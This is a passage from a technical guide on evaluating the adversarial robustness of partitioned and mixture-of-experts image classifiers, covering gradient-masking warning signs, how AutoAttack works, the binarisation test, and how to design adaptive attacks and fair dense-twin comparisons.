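A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. PGD can make the same move as FGSM and then improve on it, so if FGSM fools more images, PGD has probably got stuck. Several networks in *Divided We Fall* show this sign, and a hard router can cause it. Suppose expert A handles inputs below 0.5 with a margin of 1 + |x − 0.4|, and expert B misclassifies every input from 0.5 up. The clean input is 0.2 and ε is 0.5. FGSM moves right to 0.7 and finds a mistake. PGD with steps of ε/4 moves to 0.325 and then to 0.45, where the slope has changed sign, so it steps back to 0.325 and keeps alternating between these two points. The earlier two-expert example, in which A's margin is 1 + x, does not show this sign,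 because FGSM and PGD both end at −0.3.

Black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and do what a black-box attacker does. A black-box attack that does better is therefore a warning sign, but whether a router triggers it depends on the attack. SPSA estimates the slope from slightly altered copies of the input, so in the earlier two-expert example it goes the same wrong way as PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used SPSA for its masking check, with finite-difference steps of 0.0001 to 0.001, which are far too small to detect another expert 0.3 away. Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels. A large bright block can move the image into expert B's region if the router responds to the average pixel value, but a block of uniform colour may hardly affect a router that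 responds to a fine texture, so Square Attack can miss expert B too.

A black-box attack that fails is weak evidence that the gradients are sound. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tested a spiking object detector and argued that its gradients were not masked, because white-box attacks had a strong effect on it and adversarial images made for other models had almost none. But such images may fail because the other models are too different from the detector. The paper leaves the full AutoAttack suite and attacks that query the detector directly to future work.

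With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. In the earlier two-expert example, PGD moves left and eventually succeeds below −1, where expert A fails, so the network passes this check. If pixel values cannot fall below 0, however, PGD stops at 0 with a margin of 1 and never succeeds at any budget, so the same network fails the check.

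Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If a router uses the average of ten pixels, as in the earlier calculation, about 28 of 100,000 points would land in expert B's region and expose the problem. With 100 pixels, the chance that any point lands there is below 0.2%, so this check is of little use for a router that uses the whole image.

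Finally, a larger ε should make the attack more successful, because the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed. A partition can break this rule if the attack jumps over a weak expert's region. Suppose FGSM moves right from 0.2 and the network makes mistakes only between 0.5 and 0.7. With ε = 0.4, FGSM lands at 0.6 and succeeds, but with ε = 0.6, it lands at 0.8 and fails.

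The signs also appear in undivided networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that an iterative gradient attack on a classifier for voting data sometimes did worse as ε increased. The paper traces the masking to the limits of computer arithmetic. The models were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the computed gradient was zero on two of the model designs.

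### Why a clean checklist is not enough

Any of the five signs shows that the attack missed adversarial examples, though the cause may be a bug or a poor setting instead of masking. Checking for the signs is necessary because a sound evaluation should show none, but it is not sufficient because an unsound one may also show none. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking.

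Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, present a counterexample. Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without PNI. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first using one random draw for each gradient and then averaging 25 draws (EOT). With noise in the weights and ε = 4/255, they found the following accuracies:

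| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| One noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One noise level per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One noise level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Noise seemed to add 9 to 12 points of robust accuracy, but when the attack averaged over noise draws (EOT), the noisy networks scored 3 to 8 points below the plain one. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, perhaps partly because Popovic and colleagues added noise to fewer layers and averaged only five draws. With one noise level per layer, the transformer's accuracy was 31.07% under PGD and 25.90% with EOT, compared with 27.24% without noise.

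Their own table rules out only one warning sign, since PGD always beat FGSM. For the rest, they rely on tests by PNI's designers, so the passed checks and the evidence of masking come from different trained networks. The counterexample would be stronger if they had run all five checks on the networks in the table. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but concede that this may still miss some cases.

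EOT would not help with a deterministic router. In the earlier two-expert example, the nearest mistake is 0.3 to the right of the clean input, but PGD moves left and needs a budget of more than 1.2 to find one. It overestimates the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor of four. Suppose this happened on every test image, and true robust accuracy fell evenly from 90% with no attack to 0% at ε = 8/255. Measured accuracy under PGD would be 67.5% at 8/255, 45% at 16/255 and 0% at 32/255. This curve falls steadily to zero, as it should in an accurate evaluation, but it is 67.5 points too high at 8/255.

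Papers still use such curves as evidence against masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that its attack grows stronger with more steps and a larger ε, and cites a constant gap between the defended and undefended networks as further evidence. The gap would also be constant if the defence made the attack fail on the same share of images at every budget.

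*MemLoss* (2025) instead relies on a plateau in the attack's effect. PGD reduced its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 52.23% with 40 steps and 52.10% with 1,000, and the paper concludes that the attack had reached its potential and that the gradients were not obfuscated. The plateau shows only that extra steps no longer help this particular search. The paper also reports AutoAttack results, which are better evidence because AutoAttack includes different kinds of search.

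### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because even researchers who tried to follow good practice often tuned their attacks badly. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, APGD has checkpoints after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and more often after that. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each update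 also keeps some of the previous update's direction. The large first step would carry APGD into expert B's region in the example where PGD alternates between two points, but not in the example where the gradient leads away from B.

The first version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. Let z_i be the network's score for class i, p_i the probability that it assigns to that class, and y the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

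$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network gives the right class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the right class scores 12 points above the next class, the next class has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying all the scores by ten widens the gap to 120 points and lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

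The second version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin, so the loss becomes positive only when the network makes a mistake. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same, and a constant added to every score cancels out. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries nine wrong classes in turn and has a slightly different denominator. The loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted variant needs four. *Busting the Paper Ballot* modified the loss because its models chose between only two classes.

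In Croce and Hein's tests, the measured robustness of one CIFAR-10 model depended heavily on the attack's loss function. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%.

The DLR loss should also help against a router that scales down an expert's scores, because the scaling does not change the loss if a single expert supplies all the scores. This may be why AutoAttack found far more mistakes than PGD on the undefended mixture in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, although AutoAttack still missed many. A hard routing choice still has no derivative, whichever loss the attack uses.

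The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed budget. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class with a flat surface and moves towards that surface. FAB uses gradients of the scores, so an extremely confident network does not necessarily stop it, but a router can still send it in the wrong direction.

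Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It searches at random with up to 5,000 queries and keeps the changes that improve its objective.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Each attack in the suite fell well short of the best single attack on at least one model, with the largest gap being 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The suite works because the attacks rarely fail on the same model, but a partition that made all four attacks fail would defeat it.

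*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) describes a faster version of APGD that starts with cross-entropy loss and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best variant reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds to reduce it to 67.29%. The reverse order, DLR followed by cross-entropy, only reduced accuracy to 69.55%. All the networks tested were undivided, so the results do not show whether the new order helps against a router.

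### What the built-in warnings detect

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, but only for networks that meet three conditions. The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, and it must make predictions without using randomness or solving an optimisation problem each time. AutoAttack warns the user if a network breaks these conditions.

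AutoAttack also warns if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. This automates the black-box warning sign. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, much like a hard router's selection. Against this defence, Square Attack lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient attacks did, and AutoAttack reported 18.50% accuracy. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%.

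A mixture with a hard router can meet all three conditions because its gradient through the selected expert is not zero, its routing need not be random, and it has no optimisation loop. AutoAttack would then raise a warning only if Square Attack found mistakes that the gradient-based attacks missed. AutoAttack can also fail on fully differentiable networks, as it did on the front-end models in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024).

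The *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) has a separate version for networks that choose experts at random. According to its documentation, this version runs only the two forms of APGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. It does not include Square Attack, so it provides no comparison between black-box and gradient attacks for these networks.

### The RobustBench leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the highest entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was a very large undivided network, WideResNet-94-16, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its designers had trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The leaderboard ranks networks by the best known attack, which is not always AutoAttack. The difference matters most for components added to networks that were already robust:

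| Addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to the feature's average with the average itself. Both networks seemed more robust with MeanSparse when tested with AutoAttack, but they were less robust than the originals when tested with BPDA, which substitutes a smoother function when computing gradients. Similarly, MeanSparse raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-100 network on the RobustBench list from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy under BPDA was only 42.25%. For the neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation, adversarial examples transferred from the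 network without the block revealed the weakness.

No network on the CIFAR-10 list is a sparse mixture of experts. The closest entry uses a small mixing network to combine the outputs of two complete classifiers, and it reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

The list also provides a baseline for published mixtures. RT-ER, an adversarially trained mixture of four ResNet-18 experts, has 54.36% accuracy under AutoAttack and 75.92% on clean images. The best single ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without extra data has 52.48% under AutoAttack and 85.71% on clean images. The mixture is about 2 points more robust but nearly 10 points less accurate on clean images. The training methods differ too much to attribute either difference to the partition.

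### Planting adversarial examples

AutoAttack can fail on a new design, making the network look robust even if it isn't. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack itself. Its binarisation test builds a modified network in which adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether the attack finds them.

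The test keeps every layer of the defended network except the last. For each clean image, the evaluator draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge. The evaluator then trains a new final layer to put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If the layer cannot separate the two classes perfectly, the evaluator skips the image. Otherwise, every edge point is a known adversarial example for the clean image. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network and records how often it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

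A high score means little if the planted examples are easy to find, so the evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. Adding more inner points, or placing the new boundary closer to the edge points, makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random sampling then does about as well as the attack, the attack has not passed the test.

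They applied the test to 13 published defences and found that 11 of the original evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of these 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of those two, the original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was meant to detect adversarial images, but the original evaluation attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

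All 13 original evaluations were flawed, and the test caught 11 of them. This is the test's detection rate, not an estimate of how common flawed evaluations are. One of the two it missed had aimed its attack away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected a mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the two labels always agree on the modified network. For the other, the test was too easy, since random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the later attacks broke their defences but still failed the test. A low score is therefore a reason to improve an attack, but any adversarial examples it has found remain valid.

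*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a review with an automatic testing tool, concludes that no single procedure for detecting masking yet covers deterministic models, randomised models and newer settings such as AI agents. Partitioned networks would need their own version of the binarisation test. If each expert has its own final layer, the evaluator could replace all of these layers, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for a defence that used an ensemble of final layers.

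The router is harder to test because random edge points, like random restarts, seldom change the choice of a router that responds to the image as a whole. The planted examples would then lie in the region of the expert that handles the clean image, and PGD could find them all without running another expert. To test the attack across a routing boundary, the evaluator could first search for perturbations that change the router's choice and plant the adversarial examples there. If PGD could not find these, its failure on the original network would be no evidence that the other experts are safe.

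## How to build an adaptive attack on a partitioned network

PGD that follows gradients only through the chosen experts cannot test the others, however many steps it takes. An evaluator therefore has to design an attack for the particular partition. Carlini and colleagues suggest first asking what attack could possibly defeat the defence. They want designers to try as hard to break their own network as a future attacker would.

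*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and found a stronger attack for every one, although almost all the designers had already run adaptive attacks. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but much of their advice applies directly to partitioned networks. They start with the simplest attack and add complexity only when it fails. They target the one or two components on which the defence depends. They also insist on a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always bring the attack closer to causing a mistake.

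For a partitioned network, this advice leads to a set of searches that share one loop:

```
attack(network, x, y, ε):
    if network(x) ≠ y: return x
    for each search in [soft router, each route, margin, shared features]:
        for each restart:
            x' = random point within ε of x
            repeat T times:
                d  = direction that the search proposes at x'
                x' = x' + α · sign(d)
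                x' = clip x' to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
                if network(x') ≠ y: return x'
    for each x' from [transfer, gradient-free search]:
        if x' is within ε of x and network(x') ≠ y: return x'
    return "nothing found"
```

The searches differ only in the direction d. The test for success always uses the real network, so a wrong direction can waste time but cannot produce a false success. If the network makes random choices, the test uses its average accuracy over many runs instead of a single prediction.

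### BPDA: a soft router on the backward pass

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the network and stores the output of each layer. The backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, from the loss back to the pixels, so a layer whose derivative is zero blocks everything behind it. BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, works around such a layer in four steps:

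1. Choose a smooth function whose output is close to that of the layer.
2. Run the real network forwards, including the awkward layer.
3. On the backward pass, use the smooth function's derivative in place of the layer's own.
4. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat.

For a hard router, the natural stand-in is a soft version of the same router. Let r_i(x) be the router's score for expert i, and let s be the expert with the highest score, which alone produces the output E_s(x). The soft weights are

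$$\tilde g_i(x)=\frac{e^{k r_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{k r_j(x)}},$$

where k sets the steepness. The gradient for the attack is then

$$\nabla f(x)\approx \nabla E_s(x)+\sum_i E_i(x)\,\nabla \tilde g_i(x).$$

Ordinary PGD uses only the first term. The second term estimates how the output would change if weight moved from one expert to another. Computing it requires the output of every expert, including those the router did not select. Sparse mixtures normally skip these experts to save computation, so the evaluator has to change the code to run them.

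In the earlier two-expert example, the clean input is 0.2, and expert B misclassifies everything from 0.5 up. Expert A's own slope of +1 sends PGD left, away from the mistake. With k = 5, the second term is −1.64, so the total is −0.64 and the attack moves right. Three steps of ε/4 take it to 0.575, which the real network misclassifies.

The steepness k has to suit the distance to the boundary. In this example, the attack moves in the right direction only when k is between about 2 and 10. A steeper gate is almost flat at the clean input, and a gentler one changes too slowly everywhere. Since the right value isn't known in advance, it makes sense to try several, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27. Here, 3 and 9 would work.

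The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely. The softened attack in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* seems to have used one on both passes, since it generated its perturbations from the weighted average of all the experts. That may be one reason it lowered the undefended mixture's accuracy by only 6.5 points more than ordinary PGD did.

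BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. BPDA can also replace a derivative that exists but is unhelpful, such as the derivative of a steep soft gate.

### EOT: averaging over random routes

When a network picks its experts at random, a single gradient describes a single draw. EOT keeps the image fixed, draws several routes, computes the gradient for each and takes one step along the average:

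$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x),y)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

Here r_i is the i-th random route, and the next step uses newly drawn routes. The random error in the average falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

If the network draws one of a few experts with known probabilities, the attacker doesn't need to sample. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that the attacker can compute the average exactly by running every expert once. If every layer draws its own expert, there are usually too many combinations for this, and the attacker has to sample.

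Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, probably a fault in the attack itself. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls.

Even an attack that uses the exact average gradient can fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved this in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* for systems that draw one classifier at random from an ensemble of linear two-class classifiers. The averaged gradient is that of an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble, so PGD can miss perturbations that would fool an actual member.

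Suppose two equally likely parts have margins 0.9 − δ₁ and 0.9 − δ₂, and the perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) has ℓ2 length at most 1. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal and leads to (0.71, 0.71). Both margins are then 0.19, so the attack fools neither part. The perturbation (1, 0) lowers the first margin to −0.1 and fools the system half the time. A better optimiser would not help, because the average cross-entropy loss is 0.60 at (0.71, 0.71) but only 0.54 at (1, 0). The loss is therefore inconsistent in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues.

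Dbouk and Shanbhag propose ARC, an attack that goes through the parts one at a time. For each part, it adds a step towards that part's decision boundary and rescales the perturbation to fit the budget. It keeps the change unless the system's average accuracy rises. They prove that ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists, provided the parts are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the clean input correctly. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* later suggested visiting the parts in random order.

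### Attacking each route separately

A soft stand-in helps only if some influence from the other experts reaches the clean image. The evaluator can avoid this condition by attacking every expert in turn. For expert j with margin m_j, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; m_j(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_j(x+\delta)\ge r_i(x+\delta)\ \text{for all } i,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

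The constraint matters because an image that would fool expert j is harmless if the router sends it elsewhere. A simple way to handle it is to follow the gradient that raises r_j relative to the highest competing score whenever the router selects another expert, and to lower j's margin whenever it selects j. The final result is the lowest margin over all experts.

In the two-expert example, the run for expert B goes to B's region and finds the mistake. In the variant where B's margin is +0.5, the run for A ends with a margin of 0.7 and the run for B with 0.5, which is the true minimum. Ordinary PGD gave 0.7 in both cases. The method also works where random restarts fail. For example, if the router responds to the average of 3,072 pixel values, following its gradient raises them all together, which a random start would almost never do.

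*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar attack on decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which divide the input space into flat-sided regions and give a constant answer in each. The attack finds the closest point to the input in every region with a different answer, then keeps the closest of these points. Finding the closest point in each region is a convex problem, so the attack provably finds the smallest adversarial perturbation. An attack on neural experts has no such guarantee, because PGD may fail to find an expert's lowest margin.

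Part of the guarantee still holds when the router is linear and reads the raw pixels. Each expert's region then has flat sides too, so a linear program can determine whether any image within the budget falls inside it. The evaluator can safely skip the experts whose regions contain no such image.

The number of regions largely determined how much computation the attack by Yang and colleagues needed, and routes multiply in the same way. Attacking one router with four experts takes four runs. Ten layers with two experts each have 1,024 possible routes. A network like V-MoE picks two of 32 experts for every image patch, which gives 496 possible pairs for one patch in one layer.

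The evaluator then has to choose which ones to search. Yang and colleagues searched only the regions containing the nearest training examples whose labels differed from the classifier's prediction. For a mixture, the evaluator could similarly try the routes that the network uses for nearby training images of other classes.

*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* uses a joint attack that needs one run instead of one per expert. The attack adds two router terms to the loss of the whole network. One pushes the video away from its original expert, and the other pulls it towards the expert with the lowest router score on the clean video. This relies on the guess that the lowest-scoring expert is the weakest. With four experts, the extra compute to try them all would be modest.

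### Attacking the margin when experts fall silent

The evaluator should run one attack per wrong class k, each lowering the margin z_y − z_k, which is the true class's score minus that of k. Attacking the margin avoids two weaknesses of cross-entropy loss, which goes flat when the network is very confident and can rise while the true class still has the highest score. Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each class in turn can work better than a single untargeted attack, although the untargeted goal is easier in theory.

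An attack on a network with an expert for each class needs one more change, because the rival class's expert may be switched off at the clean input. Suppose the clean input is x = 0 and ε is 0.5. The true class's score is 1 + x, and the rival's is 10(x − 0.2) when x is above 0.2 and zero otherwise. The rival's score has no gradient at the clean input, so PGD only lowers the true class's score, moving to x = −0.5, where the margin is still 0.5. But the network misclassifies x = 0.5, where the margin is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5.

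BPDA can give the silent unit a small slope on the backward pass. If the stand-in passes 1% of the gradient, the rival's score has a slope of 0.1. The margin's slope is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the attack still moves left. The attack moves right if it first ignores the true class and only raises the rival's score, because any positive slope is then enough.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) developed this idea for undivided networks in which one term of the margin dominates the other. Its margin decomposition attack targets each term separately, then the whole margin. On several adversarially trained networks, it lowered measured robustness by over 6 points more than an attack using the DLR loss.

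### Attacking the shared front end

In many partitioned networks, the experts share early layers, and an attacker who scrambles the output of those layers doesn't need to understand the experts. Yu, Gao and Xu showed how to do this for undivided networks in *LAFEAT* (2021). They freeze the defended network, average the features of a hidden layer over the image and train a small classifier on the result. They then use PGD to attack this classifier and run the resulting image through the complete network. They tried this on seven published defences and found that images made to attack an early block often fooled the final output too. The full LAFEAT attack combines the losses from hidden layers with the loss from the network's own output.

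In a partitioned network, the best place for the extra classifier is just before the split. Its gradient then reaches the pixels without passing through the experts or any router that follows the shared layers, so nothing after the split can mask it. Masking within the shared layers would still affect the gradient, and the method cannot work on designs that share no layers.

Tramèr and colleagues describe another attack on features that suits a shared front end. The attacker picks an ordinary image x* of another class and minimises

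$$\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x^*)\|,$$

where φ(x) stands for the shared features. If the features matched exactly, every later layer would have to treat the two images alike, including a router that reads φ. An exact match is unlikely within a small budget, but a partial one may be enough. It helps to try several target images, including some that the router sends to different experts.

### Transfer and gradient-free attacks

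The last two searches take no gradients from the partitioned network. In a transfer attack, the evaluator makes adversarial examples for a substitute network and tries them on the real one. Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as similar to the defended network as possible, trained on the same data. For a partitioned network, the obvious choice is an undivided copy with the same layers but no router, or with the missing connections between experts restored. The attack should continue until the copy misclassifies the image with high confidence, because such images transfer better. Images that fool several copies at once transfer better still. Examples made on an adversarially trained copy also transfer well.

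Gradient-free attacks come last because they are slow and can take over 100,000 queries per image. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one that uses the network's scores and one that uses only its final answers. The Boundary Attack, which uses only final answers, starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This suits a hard router because the evaluator can choose starting images that the router sends to each expert. In the two-expert example, a search that starts at 1 and moves towards 0.2 stops at 0.5, well inside the budget. Existing gradient-free attacks work poorly on networks that make random choices.

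### Cost and the combined result

The searches guard against different failures, and only some become more expensive as the number of experts E grows.

| Search | Failure it guards against | Cost with E experts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft router on the backward pass | The routing choice has no derivative | E experts forwards at each step |
| Averaging over draws | Random routing makes the gradient noisy | One pass per draw, or E for an exact average |
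| Each route separately | The gradient leads away from a weak expert | E runs, or far more with several routers |
| Margin, one class at a time | The loss is flat or a rival expert is silent | One run per wrong class |
| Shared features | Parts behind the split mask the gradient | Does not depend on E |
| Transfer from an undivided copy | The partition masks gradients in any way | One extra network to train |
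| Gradient-free search | No gradient is useful | E times as many runs with one start per expert |

Combining searches multiplies the computation they require. With four experts, nine wrong classes, ten restarts and 100 steps, attacking every route and class takes 36,000 gradient computations per image. The actual number is usually lower because the attack stops as soon as it fools the network, so the searches that need the least computation should come first.

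Carlini and colleagues insist on combining the results image by image. If c(x′) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, the robust accuracy over N images is

$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,c\big(a(x)\big),$$

where a runs over all the attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool 30% of the images, with no overlap. The accuracy is then 40%, although either attack alone would suggest 70%.

This matters for mixtures because the best attack can change with training. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, PGD on the experts alone was much stronger than PGD on the whole network against the undefended CIFAR-10 mixture. After ordinary adversarial training, PGD on the whole network was stronger, leaving 53.74% accuracy compared with 73.85% for PGD on the experts alone. Even on undivided networks, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual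 Attacks* (2024) found that adding any other attack to its best one lowered the measured robustness further, though by no more than 0.52%.

### Controls

Before trusting the result on a defended network, the evaluator should check that the same code reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about 0%. Ideally, the evaluator tests two undefended networks, an ordinary undivided one and the partitioned design trained only on clean images. If accuracy falls to about zero on the first but not the second, the basic code probably works and something about the partition stops the attack. That could in principle be real robustness, but the evaluator should investigate it before anyone adds adversarial training.

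The evaluator should also enlarge the search until the results stop changing. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and mention cases that needed a million. For a partitioned network, the evaluator should increase the number of restarts, random draws and routes as well as steps. If the results are still changing, the search was too short, though stable results can also be wrong.

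To check each successful image against ε, the evaluator should save it, load it again, and compute the largest change to any value on the 0-to-1 scale used before normalisation. For a budget of 8/255, no value may change by more than 0.0314, which is eight levels in a format with 8 bits per value. The evaluator should then confirm that a fresh copy of the network, in the mode it uses for real predictions, misclassifies the saved image.

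A newly written attack should itself be tested, and Carlini and colleagues suggest running it on defences that others have already broken and on networks that the evaluator has deliberately made vulnerable. The binarisation test, with adversarial examples planted across a routing boundary, is a test of the second kind.

### Attributing a gain to the partition

If the partitioned network still scores higher than others after all these attacks, the partition may not be the cause, because such networks often have more parameters or a different training method. To find out, the evaluator needs a dense twin, which is an undivided network with the same training data, training method and number of parameters.

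A sparse mixture complicates this comparison because it uses only some of its parameters for each image. If it has four experts of 11 million weights each and runs one per image, a dense twin with 44 million weights does about four times as much computation per image, while a twin with equal computation has only 11 million weights. It is best to train both twins. If the mixture beats only the smaller one, its extra capacity could explain the gain, but if it beats both, neither capacity nor computation can explain it.

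The second comparison removes the partition and changes as little else as possible. In a network with an expert for each class, the evaluator restores the connections between the experts. In a mixture, the evaluator can keep the experts and replace the router with an equally weighted average of their outputs, or train the experts with random routing. Random routing keeps the sparse computation but prevents the experts from specialising. If the randomly routed network is just as robust, specialisation did not cause the robustness.

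Each version should exist both with and without adversarial training, which gives four main networks:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense twin | D₀ | D₁ |
| Partitioned | P₀ | P₁ |

The difference in robust accuracy P₀ − D₀ measures the effect of the partition alone, and P₁ − D₁ measures what the partition adds to adversarial training. Comparing P₁ with D₀ would attribute the benefit of adversarial training to the partition. P₀ and D₀ may both be 0% at ε = 8/255, which would hide any difference between the two networks. A smaller ε can then reveal the difference, as can the median size of the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

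Adversarial training also needs an attack that works on the partitioned network. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. One cause is that the training attack does not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learns to resist them. If PGD misses the weak experts during training, P₁ may do worse than D₁ even if the partition is harmless. Training the partitioned network with an adaptive attack would make the comparison fairer, provided the dense twin is trained with an equally strong one.

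Measuring a difference of a few points also requires several training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. With five runs of each network, the standard deviation of the difference between their average accuracies falls to 0.7 points.

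### Patterns that favour robustness or masking

The clearest sign is how much each network loses when the evaluator moves from PGD to the full set of attacks. The following invented figures show two possible outcomes for adversarially trained networks:

| Network | PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense twin | 50% | 47% |
| Partitioned, first outcome | 58% | 55% |
| Partitioned, second outcome | 58% | 46% |

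In the first outcome, both networks lose 3 points under the stronger attacks and the 8-point gain remains, which is evidence of real robustness. In the second, the partitioned network loses 12 points and ends slightly below its twin, so the whole apparent gain came from masking.

The router is probably masking gradients if most of the newly fooled images go to a different expert than their clean versions did, or if the attack on separate routes finds many mistakes that PGD missed. Transferred images that succeed where the white-box attacks fail also point to masking. If the robustness is real, the attack on separate routes should reach other experts that usually give the right answer, and the smallest harmful perturbations should be larger than those of the dense twin.

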